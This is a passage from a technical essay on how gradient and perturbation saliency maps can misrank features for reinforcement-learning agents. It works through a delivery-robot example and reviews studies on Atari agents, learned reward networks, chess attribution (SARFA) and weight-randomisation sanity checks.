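| 0.35 | 0.92 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.0023 | 10 | 2 |

The slope of the probability is more than 5,000 times larger at x = 0.3 than at x = 0.1. But the robot's choice of action makes no difference at x = 0.3, while the wrong choice at x = 0.1 reduces its return by 2.

The column for V assumes that the robot always takes the better action, so V = max(5, 2 + 10x). V is flat below the threshold. At x = 0.1, the robot heads for the charger only because its battery is low, yet the gradient of V gives the battery a score of zero. The zero is correct for small changes, since the robot would still recharge and its return would stay the same. Raising the charge to x = 0.9 would increase V from 5 to 11.

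The height of the peak depends on the temperature. The slope at the threshold is 10/(4T), which is 125 for T = 0.02 and 1.25 for T = 2. At T = 2, the slope at x = 0.1 is 0.98, so the two states get similar scores. The Q-values are the same at both temperatures, and only the amount of exploration differs. The area under the slope curve is the total change in a probability and can't exceed 1, so a more decisive policy has a taller but narrower peak. In the limit, a robot that always takes the better action has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the slope doesn't exist.

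The difference Q(continue) − Q(recharge) has none of these problems here. Its slope is 10 at every charge level.

### Averages over many states

If the state has several features, each feature's policy score is the slope of Q(continue) − Q(recharge) with respect to that feature, times the softmax factor, here p(1 − p)/T. The factor doesn't change the order of the features within a state, but it can change their order in an average over states, which researchers often use to get one score per feature for the whole agent. Suppose the robot also measures the depth of water on the floor, from 0 to 1. In 1% of the logged states, the floor is dry, the battery is exactly at the threshold, and water has no effect on the decision. In the other 99%, the robot is in a flooded corridor where the action gap is 2 in favour of recharging, and the difference between the Q-values changes by 20 per unit of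 water depth and by 10 per unit of charge. Water therefore has twice the effect of charge in nearly all states, but the average scores are about 0.127 for charge and 0.0045 for water. A researcher would conclude from these averages that charge matters nearly 30 times as much as water, because the few states at the threshold contribute almost all of the charge score.

### A steep step in the value function

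The order within a single state can go wrong too, if the output has a steep step in one feature and not in another. Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 0.5 if it has at least 30% charge at an inspection, and let z be the share of the day's parcels that are still available to deliver, worth 4 in total. Small random differences in battery drain blur the bonus threshold slightly, which gives

$$V(x,z) = 0.5\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x-0.3}{0.01}\right) + 4z, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

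At x = 0.3, the slope with respect to charge is 0.5 × 0.25/0.01 = 12.5 and the slope with respect to parcels is 4, so gradient saliency ranks charge first by a factor of about three. But moving charge across its whole range changes V by only 0.5, while moving parcels across theirs changes it by 4, so the total effects have the opposite order.

The ranking is wrong only for x between about 0.277 and 0.323, which is less than 5% of the range. Averaging over states fixes it if the states are spread evenly over all charge levels. The average slope over a range of length 1 is the difference between the function's values at the two ends, so the average slope is 4 for parcels and about 0.5 for charge.

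It doesn't fix it if the robot hovers around the threshold. For states spread evenly between 0.29 and 0.31, the average slope is

$$\frac{V(0.31,z)-V(0.29,z)}{0.02} \approx \frac{0.231}{0.02} \approx 11.6,$$

still nearly three times the score for parcels. An agent that spends its time near a threshold isn't unusual. On a cold day, the heater keeps an occupied room close to its 19 °C threshold, so an average over visited states would consist mostly of states where the policy is about to switch.

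### A line fitted across a jump

A local linear regression across a step gives a slope that depends on the window. Take a hard jump of height h, and let the samples spread evenly over a window of half-width r centred on it. If u is the distance from the jump, the output is 0 for negative u and h for positive u. The least-squares slope is the covariance of u and the output divided by the variance of u:

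$$b = \frac{E[u f(u)]}{E[u^2]} = \frac{\frac{h}{2r}\int_0^r u\,du}{r^2/3} = \frac{hr/4}{r^2/3} = \frac{3h}{4r}.$$

For a jump of 0.5, the slope is 37.5 with r = 0.01, 7.5 with r = 0.05 and 1.25 with r = 0.3. The slope for parcels is 4 at every width. The battery ranks first in a window narrower than about r = 0.094 and second in a wider one. (With the slightly blurred step in the formula for V, the order flips near 0.090, and the slope levels off at 12.5 as the window shrinks, instead of growing forever.)

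One might expect a straight line to fit a jump so badly that the researcher would notice. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in the output that the line accounts for. If z stays fixed,

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2 E[u^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)} = \frac{\frac{9h^2}{16r^2}\cdot\frac{r^2}{3}}{h^2/4} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

R² is 0.75 whatever the height of the jump and the width of the window, so it doesn't help in choosing a width, and many people would accept a value of 0.75. With normally distributed samples of standard deviation ν, the slope is about 0.40h/ν and R² is 2/π, or 0.64, again at every width. If z varies over the same half-width as x, R² is higher because V is exactly linear in z. It is 0.79 at r = 0.05, where the ranking is wrong, and 0.97 at r = 0.3, where the ranking is right.

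Usually the state to explain is not exactly at the jump. If it lies a distance c away, a window narrower than c misses the jump and gives a slope of zero, and a wider one gives

$$b = \frac{3h\,(r^2 - c^2)}{4r^3}.$$

With the robot at x = 0.32 and a hard jump at 0.3, the slope for charge is 0 at r = 0.02, 7.2 at r = 0.035 and 3.6 at r = 0.1. As the researcher widens the window, charge goes from irrelevant to most important, then to second most important.

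### Three sources of steepness

A score can be large because the policy switches actions, because the reward or the dynamics change abruptly, or because the network has a steep region that corresponds to nothing in the task.

Switching actions at a threshold changes the policy abruptly, but it doesn't by itself make V steep. Away from the threshold, the gradient of V is the gradient of Q for the best action, so V can't be steeper than the steepest Q-function. At the threshold, V is continuous but has a kink, where its slope changes from 0 to 10 in the robot example.

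Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, found a similar contrast for agents that control a noisy system at intervals of length h and receive a bonus for keeping their actions random. They proved that the gradient of the optimal value function stays below a fixed bound however short the interval. Their bound on the gradient of the optimal policy grows as h^(−1/2), so it is ten times larger when the interval is a hundred times shorter. An upper bound doesn't prove that any particular policy becomes that steep, but Pham and colleagues take it as a sign that such policies can be sensitive to small perturbations. They also compare policies by their returns rather than state by state, because two policies can differ a great deal in their actions and still perform about equally well. One would expect this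 near a threshold where the gap is small.

Value functions for robots that make contact with their surroundings often have real jumps and kinks. In *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, Banjanin and Burden (2017) simulated a simple two-legged body that lands or jumps and has to reach a target body angle. They used a smooth cost, the squared error in the angle plus a squared penalty for control effort. In the landing task, the order in which the feet touch down depends on the initial angle, and the optimal value and policy functions had kinks where that order changes. In the jumping task, the leg forces changed abruptly when one foot left the ground before the other, and both functions had jumps. The kinks and jumps persisted when they altered the model and the costs.

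In the landing task, the kink in V comes from the physics and carries over to the policy, so a kink in V doesn't have to come from a choice between two actions.

Banjanin and Burden accept that under mild conditions such points have zero volume in the state space, so an agent will almost never be exactly at one. They still advise against ignoring these points, because the number of smooth pieces grows very quickly with the complexity of the movement. If n feet land at nearly the same time in each of k strides, there can be up to (n!)^k pieces, or 13,824 for four feet and three strides. The number of dimensions doesn't grow with the number of strides, so the pieces have to become smaller, and a regression window of any practical size may cover several of them. Their examples were small models of a single movement, and they did not measure how often a trained robot comes near a border between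 pieces.

Even when the jump is real, it has no derivative, so the size of the gradient there depends partly on how sharply the network smooths it. A network that smooths a jump of 0.5 over a scale of 0.01 has a slope of 12.5 in the middle, while one that smooths it over 0.001 has a slope of 125. Both may predict returns equally well over nearly all states.

In a pure artefact, the network's output has steep spots and the expected return doesn't. The small ripples that Günther and colleagues used in their proof are an extreme version. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) gives a less contrived example from image classification. It computed gradients for a photograph that a well-known network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out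 those areas to test whether the network relied on them, and the label did not change, while the score rose slightly to 0.9966. The gradients often failed to highlight the relevant pixels in other images as well.

These gradients were high only relative to the others. The network's output was almost flat around the photograph, so the average gradient was nearly zero and even the top-ranked gradients were small. Saliency maps usually show only relative size, so a bright region may still have a very small gradient.

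A researcher can often tell the three sources apart by running the agent from states on both sides of the steep spot and recording its actions and actual returns. If the returns differ by a fixed amount however close together the states are, the jump is real. If the returns converge but the action changes, the agent is switching between actions of equal value. If neither the action nor the return changes, the steepness is an artefact.

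### Flat scores in confident policies

Saturation causes the opposite error, a near-zero score for a feature that settles the decision. At x = 0.1, for example, the robot's policy is so nearly deterministic that a slightly fuller battery would make no noticeable difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues checked how common saturation is in the same image classifier. They took 30 random photographs and gradually raised the brightness of each from black to normal. For every photograph, the score for the network's chosen label climbed early and then flattened, in most cases at about 20% of normal brightness. This happened even when the final score was well below 1, so the upper limit on probability alone doesn't explain it. The outputs before the softmax and those of the intermediate layers also flattened. Computing gradients on logits therefore avoids the factor p(1 − p) but doesn't necessarily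 avoid saturation.

This surprised them, because saturated gradients slow training and one might expect a good network not to have them. They hypothesize that a network's gradients for important features flatten only once it has learned those features well, which puts the input far from the decision boundary. They did not test this directly. If the hypothesis is correct, gradient scores get worse at identifying important features as the network gets better at using them.

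In agents that choose a continuous action, such as a motor's torque, saturation can be part of good behaviour. A "bang-bang" policy uses only the extremes, such as full power forward and full power backward. In control theory, the fastest way to move a system to a target is often to accelerate and then brake as hard as possible. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) note in *Growing Q-Networks* that bang-bang policies had done surprisingly well on standard continuous-control tasks, with no visible loss in final performance when large actions weren't penalised. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) starts from a related observation, made in 2021, that trained agents often settle at the limits of their action range.

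The gradient of such a policy is near zero almost everywhere. Many networks keep an action a within its limits by passing an unbounded number m through the tanh function, which gives

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s_j} = (1-a^2)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j}.$$

At 99.9% of full power, the factor 1 − a² is 0.002. As with the two-action softmax, this factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change the ranking of features for a single motor. But a researcher who adds up the scores over all of a robot's motors gives a motor that is about to reverse 500 times the weight of one at 99.9% power. The total then mostly describes the motors that are changing direction. A penalty on large actions should reduce the problem, and roboticists often want one already because smooth control reduces energy use and wear.

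### Where a controller needs detail

Researchers who built controllers faced a related problem long before saliency maps. Some controllers store the value function on a grid, and a grid that is fine everywhere soon becomes too large, so the designer has to decide which cells to split. A local criterion uses only information from the cell itself, such as how much V varies inside it or whether the best action differs between its corners. The first is similar to a steep value score, and the second to a steep policy score.

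Munos and Moore (1999), in *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*, proposed to take into account how a state affects other states. They call this its influence, meaning the extent to which a change at that state alters the value function elsewhere. For a fixed policy in a problem with finitely many states, a natural way to write the influence of state u on state s is as the expected number of future visits to u, with later visits discounted:

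$$I(u \mid s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = u \mid s_0 = s), \qquad V(s) = \sum_u I(u \mid s)\,R(u),$$

where R(u) is the expected reward in u. Munos and Moore combined influence with a second measure, variance, which describes how widely the returns from a state scatter around V. A cell is then worth splitting if the controller's estimate there is uncertain and other states depend on it. They illustrated the rule on a car that must climb a hill and on two problems with four-dimensional states, one about a space shuttle and one about aeroplanes that have to meet.

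A gradient score does not measure influence. It can be large at a state where the value function is steep, even if the agent never reaches that state from s and it therefore contributes nothing to the return from s.

*Adaptive Tile Coding for Value Function Approximation* directly compares the two local criteria. Its agent starts with four large tiles, stores one value for each, and splits a tile in half whenever learning stalls. One version chooses the split that would change V most, and the other chooses the split that would change the preferred action in the largest number of updates. The paper tries the second because V can vary a lot in a region where the best action is the same throughout. In 25 runs each on two standard tasks (a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, and a robot that must avoid puddles), both versions learned good policies, but the version based on the preferred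 action did better and became approximately optimal in both tasks. These are small problems with two features, and the agent had an exact model of its environment.

At first sight this result contradicts the argument that thresholds don't matter because the action gap is zero there. The robot example shows how the two fit together. If the robot switches at 0.3 + δ instead of 0.3, it takes the wrong action over an interval of length δ, and the cost rises from 0 to 10δ along it. Averaged over all charge levels, the loss is

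$$\int_0^{\delta} 10u\,du = 5\delta^2.$$

An error of 0.01 in the threshold reduces value by 0.0005 per decision. If one tile covers all charge levels from 0 to 0.5, the robot has to use the same action at all of them, and always recharging there reduces value by 0.2. A controller needs approximately correct thresholds, but making them exact adds very little value. A large policy gradient correctly shows where the threshold is, but its height does not measure how much value is lost by moving the threshold.

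The value criterion is still in use. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) splits a block of states if the difference between its highest and lowest values is large, because mixing states of different quality can affect the policy. This difference is measured over the whole block, so it is more like a total effect than a gradient, and a single steep ripple can't inflate it much. The criterion still leads to splits in regions where one action is best everywhere.

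### The action gap as a measure of a state's importance

If the slope of the policy doesn't show which decisions matter, the action gap is an obvious alternative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used a version of it to choose clips for a short video summary of an agent. They define the importance of a state as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

With two actions, this importance is the action gap. In their example of driving through a city, the choice between two streets hardly matters if both lead to the destination in about the same time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the moment before the exit is important. For the delivery robot, importance is 2 at x = 0.1, falls to its minimum of 0 at the threshold, where the policy's slope is steepest, and rises to 7 with a full battery.

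Amir and Amir tested the summaries on people. They trained three agents on a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes; the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched five-clip summaries of two agents and chose which one should play for them, earning a small bonus if they chose the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with clips of important states than with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but it held for all three in a second experiment with 48 participants.

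This is good evidence that states with a large gap are informative about how well an agent plays. It is weaker evidence that the gap is the right definition of importance, because the important clips were compared only with clips of the opening of the game and random moments. Comparing them with clips of states where the policy is steep would have been more relevant to saliency. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, on the pair where the important clips helped most, participants were no more confident with those clips than with random ones.

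The measure has limits that Amir and Amir acknowledge. If there are many actions, the worst is often one that no sensible agent would consider. A car can nearly always swerve off the road, so by this definition nearly every moment of a drive is important. The gap between the best and second-best actions avoids this problem, but it may be tiny if the two actions are nearly identical. The gap also depends on how long an action lasts. If the heater chose an action every five minutes instead of every ten, a wrong choice would do about half as much harm, and all its gaps would shrink by about half.

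The gap gives the cost of one mistake, whereas a broken sensor may cause the same mistake again and again. Suppose a fault makes an agent take the worse of two actions whenever it is in state u, and it otherwise behaves as before. The loss in expected return from a starting state s is then

$$I(u \mid s) \times \text{gap}(u),$$

where I is now the influence defined above, with visits counted under the faulty behaviour. A state with a gap of 2 that the robot visits once in a hundred runs contributes about 0.02, before discounting. A threshold state contributes nothing, even if the robot passes through it every hour.

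However, the gap gives a score to each state, not to each feature. A researcher can use it to find which decisions are worth explaining, but not to show that the battery is the reason for them.

### What a steep score is good for

A steep policy score still correctly shows what small change would alter the decision. At x = 0.3, a drop of 0.02 in charge lowers the probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.27. At x = 0.1, the same drop has no noticeable effect, and the charge would have to rise by 0.2 to bring the probability to 0.5. Someone who wants to predict when the robot will turn around, or who worries that a noisy sensor will make it switch back and forth between continuing and turning around, should look for steep scores.

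A large score can also indicate real danger. Suppose the robot is near the top of a staircase and each move forward covers 5 cm. Moving forward is worth 10 if more than 5 cm of floor is left and −40 otherwise, because the robot would fall. Turning away is worth 9.5 in either case. The policy switches at 5 cm, as the battery policy does at 0.3, but here the difference between the two actions' values jumps across zero instead of passing through it. Moving forward is better by 0.5 when slightly more than 5 cm is left, and turning away is better by 49.5 at 5 cm or less.

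The two thresholds look alike on a map of the policy, but a small sensor error can lose the agent far more at the stairs than at the battery threshold. If the difference between the Q-values changes by at most L per unit of a feature, then an error of size δ in that feature can make the agent lose at most Lδ in one decision. For the battery, an error of 0.02 loses at most 0.2. The stairs have no such limit, and misjudging the distance by 2 mm can lose 49.5. The argument that thresholds are harmless therefore requires Q to change smoothly with the feature.

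A map of V wouldn't reveal the danger very well. V falls only from 10 to 9.5 at the edge because the robot reliably turns away. Similarly, the value function in noughts and crosses isn't lowered by threats that an optimal player always blocks.

The argument also requires the agent's Q-values to be right. Suppose the robot's battery has aged since training, and continuing is now worth −1 + 10x. At x = 0.3, the robot still estimates both actions at 5, and its policy is evenly split. But continuing is now worth 2, which is 3 less than the other action. A researcher who relied on the agent's action gap would dismiss this state as unimportant. Amir and Amir had the same concern about their summaries, since a poorly trained agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. They suggested combining the judgments of several agents.

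Finally, the policy may not follow the Q-values. Many agents have a separate policy network, which need not switch actions where the two are equally good. Suppose such a network switches abruptly at x = 0.2, and the original formulas give the true action values under that policy. Recharging is worth 5 at that point and continuing is worth 4, so the expected return drops by 1 as the charge rises past 0.2. The value function has a real jump there, even though the reward and the dynamics are smooth, and the steep score at 0.2 reflects a mistake in the policy.

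## Tests in which the right answer is known

In the robot examples, we can tell which scores are wrong from the formulas for V and Q. A trained network has no such formula, so researchers need another way to check whether its saliency map is right. They can plant a feature for the agent to rely on, ask experts to label the features a decision requires, or destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. Researchers tried all three on agents between 2017 and 2022, mostly with small networks that play Atari games.

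### Hint pixels in the game screen

Greydanus and colleagues planted an answer to test the blur-based maps that they introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. To score one spot on the current frame I, they blend the frame with a blurred copy of itself, B(I):

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + B(I) \odot M .$$

The mask M is largest at the chosen spot and fades out over a few pixels, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Their agents output both a policy, with logits z_a, and an estimate of V, so each spot gets two scores:

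$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(z_a(I)-z_a(I')\big)^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I)-V(I')\big)^2 .$$

They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction and draw the results as two maps. Blurring a flat area changes nothing, so empty background always scores zero, even if its emptiness makes a move safe.

The saliency score S_π is computed from logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. The score is therefore affected by the arbitrary common term that Srinivas and Fleuret described. If a blur raises the logits of all six actions by 2, S_π is 12 even though no action's probability changes.

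Greydanus and colleagues rejected gradient maps, until then the main tool for visualising agents, because they were hard to interpret. They argued that a gradient can point towards a change in the pixels that has no physical meaning and would never appear in the game, whereas a blur is a local change that a person can understand. Their score is roughly the squared slope in the direction of the blur, and they hypothesised that restricting the direction this way makes the maps readable. Their evidence was a visual comparison, which can show that a map is easier to read but not that it is more accurate.

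In a stronger test, researchers added a few hint pixels to the top of each frame of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and lit the one that stood for the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's action, which they could do by reading the hint. Control agents got the same training, but their hint pixels were random, so they had to use the rest of the screen. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

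The blur maps clearly separated the two kinds of agent in all three games. The control agents are the best part of the design because their screens also had hint pixels, so a method that highlights any small bright object would have highlighted the hints for both kinds.

The test was fairly easy because the hints were isolated and always in the same place. The agents learned by imitation rather than from rewards, so the result supports the policy map but not the value map. Greydanus and colleagues also didn't report gradient maps for these agents, which would have been a fairer basis for keeping or rejecting that method.

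The result for gradients could have depended on which output was used. If a fully lit hint makes the agent nearly certain of its action, the action's probability saturates, so the decisive pixel can score almost zero when the gradient is taken of that probability but high when it is taken of the difference between logits.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people. They showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The right answer was the control agent. Without maps, 35.5% chose it and 48.4% chose the hint-reading agent. With maps, 58.1% chose the control agent, a gain of seven students out of 31, and 25.8% chose the hint-reading agent. In each condition, 16.1% couldn't tell.

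Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of the students said the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball. Afterwards, 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. Everyone watched the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same clips twice. Repeated viewing is a harder way to explain the shift towards the hint pixels, though the students may only have been reporting what the map had coloured in. Even with the maps, a quarter of them still chose the wrong agent.

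### A supposedly memorised strategy

Rosynski and colleagues claim that gradient-based maps can expose an agent that has memorised its moves. Their example is a dueling network that plays Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots at fish. The submarine stayed within a narrow band of depths and shot left or right when something appeared there. In a guided backpropagation map of the advantage stream, a fish in that band had stronger gradients than two fish at other depths. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised its behaviour and could hardly cope with changes such as fish swimming diagonally.

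This is a plausible prediction, but they didn't change the game to test it, and nobody had planted the strategy beforehand. A viewer can see without a saliency map that the submarine stays at one depth. Fish at other depths are less of a threat to a submarine that never goes there, so weak gradients on them could also come from an agent that responds well to whatever enters its depth range. An agent that had memorised its moves would make them regardless of the fish, but this one shot when something appeared.

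In a second, perhaps more informative map from the same agent, the value stream had strong gradients on the oxygen bar, although the agent had never learned to surface. An empty bar predicts the end of the game, so the bar's level is relevant to the return whether or not the agent can refill it. Someone who took the map as an explanation of behaviour would wrongly expect the submarine to go up for air.

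Rosynski and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by the gradient of one chosen output. It should show what matters for a particular action, but they found no visible relationship between the highlighted features and the action the agent took.

### Learned rewards with a known original

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tested saliency on networks that predict reward. Developers train such networks on human behaviour or feedback when they can't write down the reward, and want to find any mistakes in the networks before training an agent on their predictions. Michaud and colleagues used games with a known reward and trained their networks to reproduce it from recordings of expert play. They could then compare each network's predictions with the true reward, train an agent on those predictions,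 and measure how much true reward the agent earned.

In Michaud and colleagues' first game, the agent walks across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. To compute it correctly, a network needs the screen before the move to locate the goal and the screen after the move to determine whether the agent is on it. The gradients were large for the second screen and small for the first. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was.

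The researchers tested this with hand-made screens. With no goal on the screen, the network output about 1 instead of 0. With two goals, one of which the agent had just reached, it output about 0 instead of 1, and with many goals it output a negative number. The gradient map had led the researchers to a real flaw, but most of the evidence for it came from the hand-made screens.

The map was much less useful for predicting whether the flaw mattered. In a new version of the game with goals in both corners, the network's outputs changed substantially and were wrong, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. They still favored reaching a goal, and an agent trained on them earned almost the same true reward as one trained on the true reward.

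There is a general reason for this. Take any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the added terms are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = -\Phi(s_0),$$

provided that Φ is zero at the end of the episode, or bounded if the episode never ends. Everything except the first term cancels. All policies lose the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the same. But the gradient of the reward now includes the gradient of Φ, which can be as large as one likes for any feature. A saliency map of the reward would highlight these features correctly, and they would have no effect on what a well-trained agent does.

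Michaud and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Atari games, this time with blur maps. The ball was the most salient object for a reward network in Breakout, while in Seaquest it was the score display. The Seaquest display updates immediately when the player scores, so the network only had to notice that the digits had changed. (Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work.) Hiding the display left the predicted rewards in Breakout unchanged and made those in Seaquest much noisier, just as the maps suggested. Michaud and colleagues then trained agents with the display shown or hidden, and measured their true returns:

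| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the display reduced the return from the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although the maps suggested it would do more damage in Seaquest. It also affected the agents trained on the true reward, so comparing the two columns is fairer. In Seaquest, the learned reward produced 41% as much return as the true reward with the display and 58% without it; in Breakout, the figures were 39% and 35%. The table gives no measure of spread, so small differences may be noise, but nothing in it suggests that losing the most salient feature ruined the Seaquest reward.

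Michaud and colleagues call saliency a conservative method for this purpose because it picks up major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They do not claim that it finds every major difference, and they warn that their methods could give a false sense of security.

### Chess pieces marked by experts

The blur formula S_π adds up changes across all actions, so a feature can get a high score even if it has little to do with the action the agent chose. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) in *Explain Your Move* to correct this. They illustrate the problem with a chess position in which Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so older methods mark it as important. These methods also mark a black pawn whose removal would make a different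 bishop move more attractive.

SARFA removes one piece at a time and computes two quantities. The first is specificity, the drop in the chosen action's share of a softmax over Q-values:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a), \qquad P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},$$

where â is the chosen action and s′ is the position without the piece. If the removal lowers all Q-values equally, Δp is zero. The second quantity is relevance, which is meant to be low if the removal mainly rearranges the alternatives. SARFA computes a softmax over the actions other than â, before and after the removal, and measures the difference D between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical. It then converts D to K = 1/(1 + D) and takes the harmonic mean of both quantities:

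$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

The harmonic mean is low if either quantity is close to zero. For example, suppose three moves have Q-values of 3, 1 and 1, and the agent chooses the first:

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, which helps all moves equally | 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight, which only the chosen move needs | 0, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
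| Pawn, which blocks the second move | 3, 3, 1 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The specificity term fully corrects the queen's score. The relevance term has less effect on the pawn's score, which would have been 0.48 with K = 1. With only two equally good alternatives, D cannot exceed ln 2, so K never falls below 0.59. K can fall further when there are more alternatives, as there usually are in chess.

The softmax also reintroduces saturation. If the chosen move leads both alternatives by 10 and removing a piece halves the lead to 5, the score is only about 0.03. Changing the units of Q has a similar effect, so the scores depend on whether Q is measured in pawns or hundredths of a pawn.

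To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles that each have one correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that were important for the move, and a majority vote set the labels. SARFA's scores agreed with these labels with an AUC of 0.92, which means that a marked piece outscored an unmarked one about 92% of the time. SARFA did better than the blur formulas and a method that uses the change in Q for the chosen move. Its harmonic mean of Δp and K also did better than either one alone. Removing a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant left the AUC at 0.92.

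The labels show which pieces strong players consider important, but these may not be the pieces that determined Stockfish's choice. Huber, Limmer and André later made this objection when presenting their own benchmark. If a program finds the right move for an unusual reason, a faithful map will score lower than one that resembles human reasoning. The objection is weaker for puzzles than for ordinary positions, because a puzzle often has one winning line and any player who calculates it has to consider the same pieces. It still applies to puzzles, though, and it would be much stronger for an agent that plays badly, because the agent's reasons may have little to do with the expert's.

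Puri and colleagues also gave 15 puzzles to 40 club-level players. The players solved 56.67% without a saliency map, 72.41% with maps from SARFA, 40.84% with maps from blur-based scores and 24.60% with maps from the change in Q. Puri and colleagues describe the last method as marginally better than no map, but their table contradicts this. If the table is right, a poor map can make players solve fewer puzzles than they would without one. They report no measure of spread for these percentages.

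Puri and colleagues acknowledge some gaps in SARFA. It can't score an empty square, since there is nothing to remove, although an open file is often the reason for a move. It also removes pieces one at a time, so if two knights guard the same square and one guard is enough, removing either changes nothing and both may score zero.

### Randomising the weights

A cruder kind of test needs neither experts nor planted hints. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer or block at a time, from the output layer towards the input. After each step they computed a new map for the same picture and compared it with the original, using two measures of visual similarity and rank correlation, which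 compares the order of the pixels by score.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation, the variant that Rosynski and colleagues preferred, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

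In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what distinguishes one digit from another, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. But guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

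A linear model f(x) = w·x shows why gradients pass a test that randomizes the weights. Its gradient is w, so random weights give a map of random noise. Gradient times input gives w_j x_j for each pixel, which is zero wherever the picture is black, so the outline of the picture stays visible whatever the weights are.

Even plain gradients can partly show the picture, though. Consider a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel is

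$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l} \mathbf{1}_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

where the indicator is 1 if the filter's result at that position was positive and 0 otherwise. In a uniform area, the indicators are all the same and so are the gradients. They differ at edges, so the map outlines the objects in the picture even if the filter is random. A game screen with small figures on a black background is full of such edges, and a map that outlines the ball and the paddle is therefore weak evidence that the agent uses them.

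Rosynski and colleagues say that the criticism of guided backpropagation doesn't seem to apply to agents. They observed that better-trained agents had stronger and clearer gradients, which suggests that the maps depend on the weights to some extent, but they didn't run the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers some indirect support. It used images of several objects and trained separate classifiers to identify different ones. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight it, so a method can fail the original test because of the pictures.

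A method can also pass for the wrong reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. The map then changes, but this is only weak evidence that the original map was right.

Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A map that stays the same when the learned weights are gone can't be showing what the network learned (allowing for the problem with single-object pictures), but one that changes may still be meaningless or misleading. For example, a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the pixels accordingly would pass. The parcel robot's misleading gradient, which ranked battery charge above parcels, would also pass, because random weights would change both slopes.

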